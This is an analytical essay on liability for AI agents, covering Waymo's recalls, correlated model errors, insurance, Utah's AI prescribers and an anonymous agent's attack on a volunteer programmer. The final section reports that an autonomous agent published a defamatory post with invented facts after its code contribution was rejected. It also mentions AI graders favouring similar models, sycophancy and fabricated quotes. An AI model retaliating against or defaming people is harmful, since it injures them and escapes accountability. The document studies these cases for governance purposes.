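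Incentives work on self-interest, but Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Incentives may also address the wrong fault. A chief executive who enriches himself has bad motives, but an AI agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may lack the competence to handle it, and a bonus would not help. Monitoring is difficult because agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Companies can use other AI systems to monitor agents, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Enforcement is also difficult because penalties may not deter an agent, and dismissing it can be costly for a business that depends on it.

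Someone who favors judging outcomes can accept nearly all of this and say that it doesn't matter. On this view, the court makes the company pay for the harm, and the company, which has the engineers and the data, works out how to prevent similar harm. The court doesn't need to motivate, watch or punish the model. As with medicines, neither the court nor the company has to understand fully how the product works.

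In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt also recommends liability, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm and pay for it. But he warns against copying the ordinary law of agency too closely. Under that law, a person's responsibility for an agent depends on how much they control it, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Kolt also doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harms when agents are so unpredictable.

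Holding specialized agents to a higher standard could also backfire, because large companies might then avoid building them. For example, a company might decline to build a carefully tested counseling program, for fear of being held to a counselor's standard, while millions of people go on using its general chatbot for counseling.

So the two views conflict less than they first appear to. Liability for outcomes avoids Kolt's problems with incentives and enforcement, since the company does care about money, but the monitoring problem remains because the company still has to find out which changes to the model reduce the harm. A court can decide a case without understanding the model, but only because it leaves the company to gain that understanding or find a substitute for it.

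For distressed users, the substitute is fairly good. OpenAI has more than a million relevant conversations a week, so it can compare two versions of a model quickly, although it measures responses rather than deaths. An agent that does something disastrous once in a billion tasks is a much harder case. The company may see no example before the first disaster and have only that one afterward. It could train the model not to repeat that act without knowing whether it had changed the disposition behind it.

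A company in that position can respond to the threat of damages by limiting what the model may do or who may use it, as Character.AI did with minors. This can prevent a good deal of harm even if no one understands the model. It is also a blunt remedy, because teenagers who had been using the app safely lost access too.

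## Robotaxis: the same mistake in every copy

A company can correct a fault more easily if it can trace the cause and owns every machine that runs the software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has both advantages. When its cars began driving past stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, it found the cause and updated about 3,000 cars within two months. Until the update, all of them had the same fault, which is rarely true of human drivers.

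### Why the cars passed school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that other such incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations.

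Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions.

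Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed an update in all 3,067 affected cars that stopped them from prioritizing the bus's path over the requirement to stay stopped. The later recall was largely a formality, since Waymo owned every car and had already updated the software.

NHTSA still pressed for answers. On November 24, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo would keep its cars off the road when students were traveling, as the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. Nine days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded video of each incident, the path the car had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, and an explanation of the decision-making behind each possible violation. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day, to a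 maximum of about $139 million. Police investigating a human driver can't get a comparable record of what the driver expected a bus to do.

### What happened after the update

The violations continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the Austin district's complaint that five violations came after Waymo gave assurances about its software on November 5. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but that can't explain later cases. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on March 25.

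One of these later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, passed the same bus.

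In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining occurred after the update. But 19 of the Austin district's first 23 incidents came before it, so NHTSA presumably has a longer list. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

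Waymo has had even more trouble with closed freeway lanes. On April 19, 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated them and began sending them back on June 25.

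Eleven more incidents followed between October 1 and November 9, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt, but California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and had no permanent fix by the end of the month. On the same day, it issued a second recall of the whole fleet because cars did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

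### Waymo's record against human drivers

Despite the recalls, the cars seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
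|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo chose the method, and one adjustment raises the human injury figure to account for crashes that people never report. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently examined about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

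Even around school buses, the cars may have been no worse than the average driver. A 2025 survey of American school bus drivers implied that motorists illegally pass buses about 39 million times in a school year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they make about 12 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo's cars drove 21 million miles in Austin through June 2026. Even if only 4 million of those miles fell in the months when the district counted its 23 violations, the cars' rate would be below six per million. The comparison is very rough because cities have more school buses per mile than the country as a whole.

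Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show how dangerous the closed-lane fault was. An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed over time, which is where a fleet with shared software differs most from a city of human drivers.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose *n* drivers each have a probability *p* of making a certain mistake on a given day. The expected number of mistakes is *np*, whether or not the drivers resemble each other. Their resemblance does affect the variance, which measures how far the number tends to be from that average.

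Each driver contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. If the correlation between any two drivers' mistakes is *r*, each driver also contributes *rp*(1 − *p*) for every one of the *n* − 1 others. Adding this up for all the drivers gives

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The standard deviation is the square root of this. For 1,000 drivers with a 1% chance of a mistake, it works out as follows.

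| Correlation *r* | Expected mistakes per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | 99 |

If 1,000 drivers make mistakes independently, they make between 2 and 20 in total on almost every day, so a city can plan how many ambulances it needs. If the correlation between their mistakes is 1, there are no mistakes on 99% of days, and on the remaining 1% all 1,000 drivers make the same one.

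The middle row is more realistic, and even its small correlation has a large effect. The formula does not determine the exact pattern of mistakes, but under one standard model, the beta-binomial, nearly two days in three would have none and about one day in 40 would have more than 100. Someone who watched such a fleet for a week and saw few or no mistakes would therefore learn much less about it than they might think.

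Waymo's freeway incidents cluster in this way. The July recall notice lists 13 over 38 days, 7 of them on May 18. If the incidents had been independent and equally likely on every day, the chance of 7 or more on a given day would have been less than one in ten million. The cars presumably met the same confusing cones. Such cones can confuse people too, but human drivers vary in how they react, and some will notice the workers in the lane ahead.

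### When different models make the same errors

Buying software from several companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

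*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also that a model asked to grade others tends to favor those whose mistakes resemble its own. This weakens the case for using a second company's model to check the first, as one might have done in METR's inquiry. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, they have more of their remaining mistakes in common.

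The similarity extends to questions without right answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

Correlated mistakes can be especially harsh for people looking for work. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a well-qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same program with the same settings, that chance is one in five.

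Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary program is objectionable because every copy makes the same mistake. One employer with a silly hiring rule does little harm, because a rejected applicant can go elsewhere. If a whole industry uses the rule, it shuts her out. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such decisions, which would help the applicant, although an employer might reasonably object to rejecting people by lottery.

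Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) by comparing how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Training the systems on the same data reliably made shared failures more common, while building them from the same underlying model had a less consistent effect. A 2023 follow-up led by Connor Toups studied commercial and research systems on 11 datasets and found some people whom every system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

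Toups and colleagues also found a racial disparity in the failures that models shared when diagnosing skin conditions, but not in those that doctors shared. Hill had argued, without giving an example, that AI might discriminate in unfamiliar ways, and this disparity may be a modest example.

Employers can end up in this position even when each chooses sensibly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled two firms that can each rank applicants with their own staff or with a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both choose it, the second firm to hire picks from the same ranking, errors included, and loses the benefit of an independent one. Together, the firms can then hire worse people than if both had relied on their less accurate staff. This result is theoretical,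 and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

### People who fail together

Human errors are not independent either. Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, set very high sales targets for its branch staff and encouraged them to sell each customer eight products. Over several years, employees opened accounts customers had not requested. By 2016 the bank had fired about 5,300 people over this, and it later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might be unauthorized. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

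A shared incentive led these employees, who each had their own mind, to commit the same misconduct in branches across the country. So a defender of the continuity reply can fairly say that law has dealt with correlated failure before. Investigators could also look for the cause of the misconduct in one place, the bank's sales targets.

The two cases still differ in degree. Many Wells Fargo employees refused to cheat, some complained to the bank's ethics line, and others talked to the *Los Angeles Times*, which reported on the pressure to sell in 2013. These differences between employees kept the correlation well below 1 and produced witnesses. Any Waymo car that met the conditions for the school bus fault would make the same mistake, and the fleet had no equivalent of the employees who refused or complained.

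Mistakes are much easier to fix when every car runs a copy of the same software. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, whereas a state that wanted a million people to drive differently around school buses could only advertise, write tickets and wait for them to change. Unlike a new human driver, who starts as a beginner, a new Waymo car also starts with everything the engineers have learned so far. Over many years, these advantages may matter more than the clustering of mistakes, and they are probably part of why Waymo's crash rates are so low.

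However, the advantage depends on a correct diagnosis, as the return of the freeway problem showed. It also depends on the company's control over every copy, which a developer gives up when it lets anyone download a model's weights. An update can also spread a fault as quickly as a repair, and it was an update that introduced the school bus problem. A company can release each version to a few cars first, as Waymo did with its repair, but a trial in August may miss a fault that appears only when school starts in September.

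### One driver or three thousand

In early 2026, an Austin school police official said that 98% of drivers cited for passing a school bus are never cited again. He thought people learn from a ticket and Waymo's software had not. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet encounters far more school buses in a year than one person does. Waymo's fleet had more than 20 violations in a few months, so it should have lost its license if it counts as one driver, although most of the individual cars had a clean record.

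Whether to treat a fleet as one driver or many depends on the fault. When the fault is in the shared software, the fleet behaves like a single driver, so it makes little sense to suspend only the car that was caught. California's freeway ban accordingly covered every car. But a dirty sensor or a remote worker's wrong answer may affect only one car, and grounding the fleet for it would put more people back behind the wheel, where they crash more often than robotaxis do.

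The choice also affects negligence. When a delivery driver runs a red light, the employer learns about that driver but not much about the others. When a Waymo car passes a school bus because of its software, the company learns that the rest of the fleet may do the same. One accident would therefore put the company on notice about every car running that software, whereas a dog's first bite puts its owner on notice only about that dog. A second accident from the same cause should be much easier to blame on the company, even if its cars are safer than human drivers on average. Shared software also makes it easier for victims to sue together, as the applicants in the Workday case are trying to do.

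Victims who win together may still not be compensated in full if the company can't pay. Suppose a firm worth $200 million runs 1,000 agents, each of which might cause $1 million of damage. It can easily pay ten victims a year. If all the agents fail on the same day, it owes $1 billion and its victims get at most 20 cents on the dollar. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Such a firm has too little reason to prevent the worst case, because it expects to pay for only part of the harm. Alphabet is rich enough to avoid this problem with Waymo, but many businesses that use AI agents are not.

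### Why insurers are wary

People usually insure against large, unlikely losses, but insurance works best when the losses are independent. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $20 million covers a year's claims more than 99% of the time. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, the insurer has to charge about $11,000 per policy to break even.

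If all the customers use the same AI model and fail together, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion to survive the bad year. Keeping that money available costs $50 million a year, so each policy has to cost about $60,000, even though the customers are no more likely to cause harm than before. Insurers call this accumulation risk and already face it with hurricanes, which damage houses all along a coast at once.

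In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, showing how one software error can affect many machines at once. The insurance analyst Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a faulty AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced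 optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business with such an exclusion has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, and may not have enough money to compensate the people harmed.

Other insurers see an opportunity, and a few now sell policies specifically for AI failures. They can limit how much they cover and ask customers to test their systems first. Such testing may improve safety as much as a regulator's inspection. Government help also has a precedent. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress agreed the next year to share the largest losses.

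An insurer could also spread its policies among customers who use different models, much as it avoids insuring only houses in Florida. It would need to know which model each customer relies on, including models hidden inside other companies' products. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would protect the insurer less than it appears to, because the best models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same things.

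## Utah's AI prescribers: earning trust when the software keeps changing

Insurers and licensing boards judge people largely by their past, but an AI model's good record may belong to a version its developer has since replaced. Utah faces this problem because it lets AI systems issue prescriptions and loosens supervision as good results accumulate.

### The pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company's product for up to a year at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed such an agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions under it in January 2026. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or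 refers her to a physician. It can renew about 190 common drugs but cannot start a new one or change a dose.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians supervise Doctronic's AI in three stages, each lighter than the last. Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, has a similar arrangement. Nolla Health's AI goes further and has been writing initial prescriptions for acne since October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot.

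| Company | Physician approves each prescription | Physician reviews each one afterward | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% every month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Nolla's stages somewhat differently. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before it advances, and the final checks are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

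In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept it running. After about three months, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found ways someone might manipulate the system. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point.

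The office has since extended Doctronic's first stage from 250 reviewed cases in total to 250 in each group of medications. This is sensible, because an AI that renews asthma inhalers well might still make mistakes with heart drugs. The same reasoning seems to apply to a new version of the AI.

### How a doctor earns trust

An American doctor usually spends four years in medical school and at least three more treating patients under supervision. She passes national exams, and a state board licenses her and can discipline her. A federal database has recorded malpractice payments and disciplinary actions since 1990, so a doctor who loses her license in one state can't easily start over in another. These safeguards depend on the person who passed the exams being the one who sees the patients.

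Doctors' performance can also change over time. In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared older Americans treated in hospital by doctors of different ages. About 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or over, although the gap disappeared among doctors who saw many patients. Skills may fade, or younger doctors may have learned newer methods. Either way, the difference builds up over decades, which gives a licensing board time to notice.

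A board can also learn a lot about a person from a short exam, since someone who can manage a complicated case of diabetes will very probably remember to ask whether a patient is pregnant. A model may get a hard question right and then an easy one wrong, so the state has to rely more on counting cases.

### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in each case with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it makes none in *n* cases is

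(1 − *p*)^*n*

After *n* cases without an error, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with that record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. That rate is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

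Even if Nolla made no errors with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 33. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most errors would cause nothing worse than irritated skin. But Doctronic's list includes the blood thinner apixaban, and a mistake with it can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding. An error rate of 0.24% would mean 2,400 errors in a million renewals. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases, a company would need about 30,000 cases without one, or about 47,000 with only one.

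The pilots measure how often the AI agrees with physicians, not how often it errs, and they allow some disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests. It could pass with four disagreements even if its long-run disagreement rate were above 3%. Some disagreements will be the physician's mistake, so in its *Regulatory Relief Process* the office sensibly tells companies to compare them with how often physicians disagree with each other. But agreement can also hide errors, if the physician misses the same problem as the AI or has stopped reading carefully after 90 good prescriptions in a row.

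A company could test its AI on 30,000 simulated patients in a day, far more than anyone could ask of a medical student. Physicians would then need 1,000 hours to judge the results, at two minutes per case, and simulated patients probably describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones.

### How much evidence survives an update

These figures describe one version of the system, and AI companies replace versions quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. A company that built a prescriber on such models and adopted each new one could change models several times before its 500th patient.

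An updated AI prescriber could be more dangerous to patients if it guesses slightly more often, even if it has more medical knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon scored well above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking that October. But on questions it could not answer correctly, it guessed 11% of the time, compared with 4% for Argon.

Behavior can shift even when the product's name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around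 the code. A person reading the answer could ignore the marks, but they would have broken any software that ran the code automatically. These models are long obsolete, but updates can still change behavior unexpectedly, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one made GPT-4o flatter its users.

Evidence about the old version is still useful after an update, however. If two versions give the same answer in a case, they are either both right or both wrong. The new version's error rate therefore can't exceed the old version's error rate plus the rate at which their answers differ. Suppose the old version had 500 clean cases, which puts its error rate at no more than 0.6%, and the company then runs both versions on 3,000 recorded cases and finds no differences. By the rule of three, the versions differ in at most 0.1% of cases. The new version's bound is then about 0.7%, with slightly less confidence because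 either estimate could be wrong. A computer can check whether the answers match, so no physician has to judge the 3,000 cases.

Engineers call this a regression test, and it works best when the input is fixed. But a prescribing AI interviews its patients, so its input depends on what it asks. If the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the recorded case contains no answer, and the company has to simulate the patient or find a new one. The test is also least useful for the large improvements that companies most want to make, because these change many of the AI's answers.

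Utah's agreements address software changes only indirectly. Doctronic's agreement anticipates feeding treatment results back into the AI's training, but its review schedule is based on the number of patients and does not restart when the model changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. A new model would need fresh approval if it departed from that proposal, so whether approval is needed depends largely on how precisely the proposal describes the software.

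A severe adverse event sends a pilot back to full human review, but only after a patient has been harmed. The state's other safeguard is monitoring. The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* promises that independent experts will check the AI "not just during the initial test, but every day it's in use". This should expose common faults quickly but could miss rare ones for months. Suppose an update introduces an error into one renewal in 1,000, and physicians review 10% of the 2,000 renewals a company handles each month. They would have an 18% chance of seeing the error in any given month, so they would be more likely than not to miss it for three months.

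### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more direct answer for medical devices that use AI. Since 2022, federal law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might retrain a program that reads X-rays to work with a new scanner, as long as its accuracy on a set test stays above an agreed level.

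Utah could copy this by specifying which tests an update must pass and how many cases physicians must review again afterward. The plan would be harder to write for a system built on a general language model. A company can measure how well an X-ray program does its one main job, but a new language model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways, and the company using it may not know what they are.

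Such a company can avoid surprises through version pinning, which means continuing to use one specific version of a model after newer ones come out. The track record then stays relevant. But developers eventually retire old versions, sometimes with only a few months' notice, and a pinned model keeps its faults and outdated medical knowledge. The company can also change the AI's behavior by rewriting its instructions, even if the model stays the same.

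Aviation has more experience with approving a design once and copying it many times. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, and each plane then has to match that design. A manufacturer that changes the design needs approval for the change but can often rely on old evidence for the rest. This avoids much repeated testing, but it can fail badly when a change affects more than regulators realize. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as a version of a plane it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, but the FAA staff responsible for pilot training learned of this only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

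Aviation safety also depends on more than a record of safe flights. The FAA wants failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to show this by testing. Engineers instead examine the design, work out how each part could fail, and add backups. Nobody can yet do this with a language model's weights. This opacity makes a track record more important for AI than for aircraft, but rapid updates make that record less reliable.

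### Trusting the developer instead

A defender of the continuity reply can answer that people trust organizations that change all the time. A good hospital replaces its nurses, surgeons and eventually its director without losing its reputation. Patients rely on how it hires, supervises and corrects its staff. On this view, people should place their trust in the developer, which persists through every update and can lose customers if it releases a bad one.

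The FDA tried something like this between 2017 and 2022. Nine companies, including Apple and Roche, let the agency assess how they built and monitored software, so that those with good practices could get a lighter review of later products. The FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a program. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would apply a similar idea to AI medicine: "Instead of regulating code, we regulate the service." The state would license the AI as a type of healthcare provider and require insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover.

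This has considerable merit because a regulator can learn whether a company tests its updates, reports its mistakes and withdraws bad versions promptly, and that information remains useful after the next release. Utah already considers an applicant's track record when it reviews a proposal.

But a reputation for good updates takes a long time to establish statistically, because it depends on the number of updates rather than the number of patients, and there are far fewer updates. After a company has released 20 updates without a serious fault, the chance of one in the next update could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 clean updates, or 25 years at one a month. Boeing had a century of experience and an excellent reputation when it built the 737 MAX, while Doctronic has been serving patients only since 2023.

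The comparison with a hospital also assumes gradual change. A hospital's new surgeon trained much as her colleagues did, and they can watch her work. Updating a shared model is more like replacing every surgeon overnight with people from a school that had just opened. Patients might still trust the hospital's management, but they would be foolish to rely on last year's survival rates.

For now, Utah also relies on an individual's reputation, since every prescription goes out under a human physician's license. But the licensing division agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled without them. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the patient, but it also means the risk of discipline gives her little reason to check what the latest version is doing, although an injured patient can still sue.

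## An AI agent with no known owner: when there is nobody to sue

A patient harmed by one of Utah's AI prescribers can find a defendant, because there is a company behind the software and a physician's name on the prescription. Legal remedies for opaque agents nearly always depend on having such a defendant. But in February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, who had no way of knowing who was running it.

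### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, offered a small change to make the code faster. According to Willison (2026), the account was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue", and its change was clearly the work of an AI. Shambaugh declined it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and that he had written up this task for a beginner to learn from.

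The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and included invented facts. He worked out from its activity records that the post came 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night, which suggests that a program was running the account. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

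Nearly a week later the operator came forward, but only anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator explained that the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own and gives it a "soul" file, a page of plain English describing its personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, but kept the agent running for six days afterward.

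Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Outsiders can do little more than guess, because only the operator has the agent's full records. The operator had also switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh had the agent's public activity and an unsigned statement to work from, while METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI.

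Someone who lets a program publish anything about strangers has probably failed to take reasonable care, and under California's section 1714.46 the operator could not argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously. But both rules require a defendant. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed "John Doe" and asked a court to order GitHub, which hosted the account, to disclose what it knew about the account holder. American courts usually want some evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and calling someone prejudiced is often an opinion rather than defamation. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, broadly protects GitHub itself from liability for what its users post.

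Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it went quiet on GitHub. This was a fairly good outcome, but it depended entirely on the operator's willingness to comply.

The news site Ars Technica covered the attack using quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. This time, readers knew whom to blame. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologized.

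### Why a poor or hidden operator takes too little care

Even a victim who finds the operator may recover very little, because the operator may be judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too few precautions and may also take up activities that are too risky for society.

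Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, perhaps by corrupting a hospital's records, and a $20,000 precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, so the precaution is worth $90,000 to society. But an operator with $500,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution cuts its own expected loss from $5,000 to $500, a saving of $4,500. If victims can trace the operator one time in five, the saving falls to $900.

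| Operator's assets | Saving if always traced | Saving if traced one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90,000 | $18,000 |
| $3 million | $27,000 | $5,400 |
| $500,000 | $4,500 | $900 |
| $50,000 | $450 | $90 |

Every figure in the last column is below $20,000, so even an operator who could pay the damages in full would skip the precaution. Multiplying the damages by five would run into the deterrence trap that Coffee described for corporations, because the operator would then need $50 million to pay them. A negligence rule, which spares a careful operator all liability, would help only slightly, raising the saving for the operator with $500,000 from $4,500 to $5,000.

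In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil addresses harms so large that nobody could pay for them. He suggests that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for near misses. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 10% chance of a related accident that does only $1 million of damage. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million. If courts would add $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company would also expect to pay $100 million, and it would still exist to pay the damages after that accident.

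This only works if a near miss comes first and a court can estimate how near it was. American courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution rarely permits awards of ten or more times the victim's loss, and the award in this example is a thousand times the loss. Above all, the threat has no effect on an operator with $500,000, who could already lose everything in an ordinary judgment.

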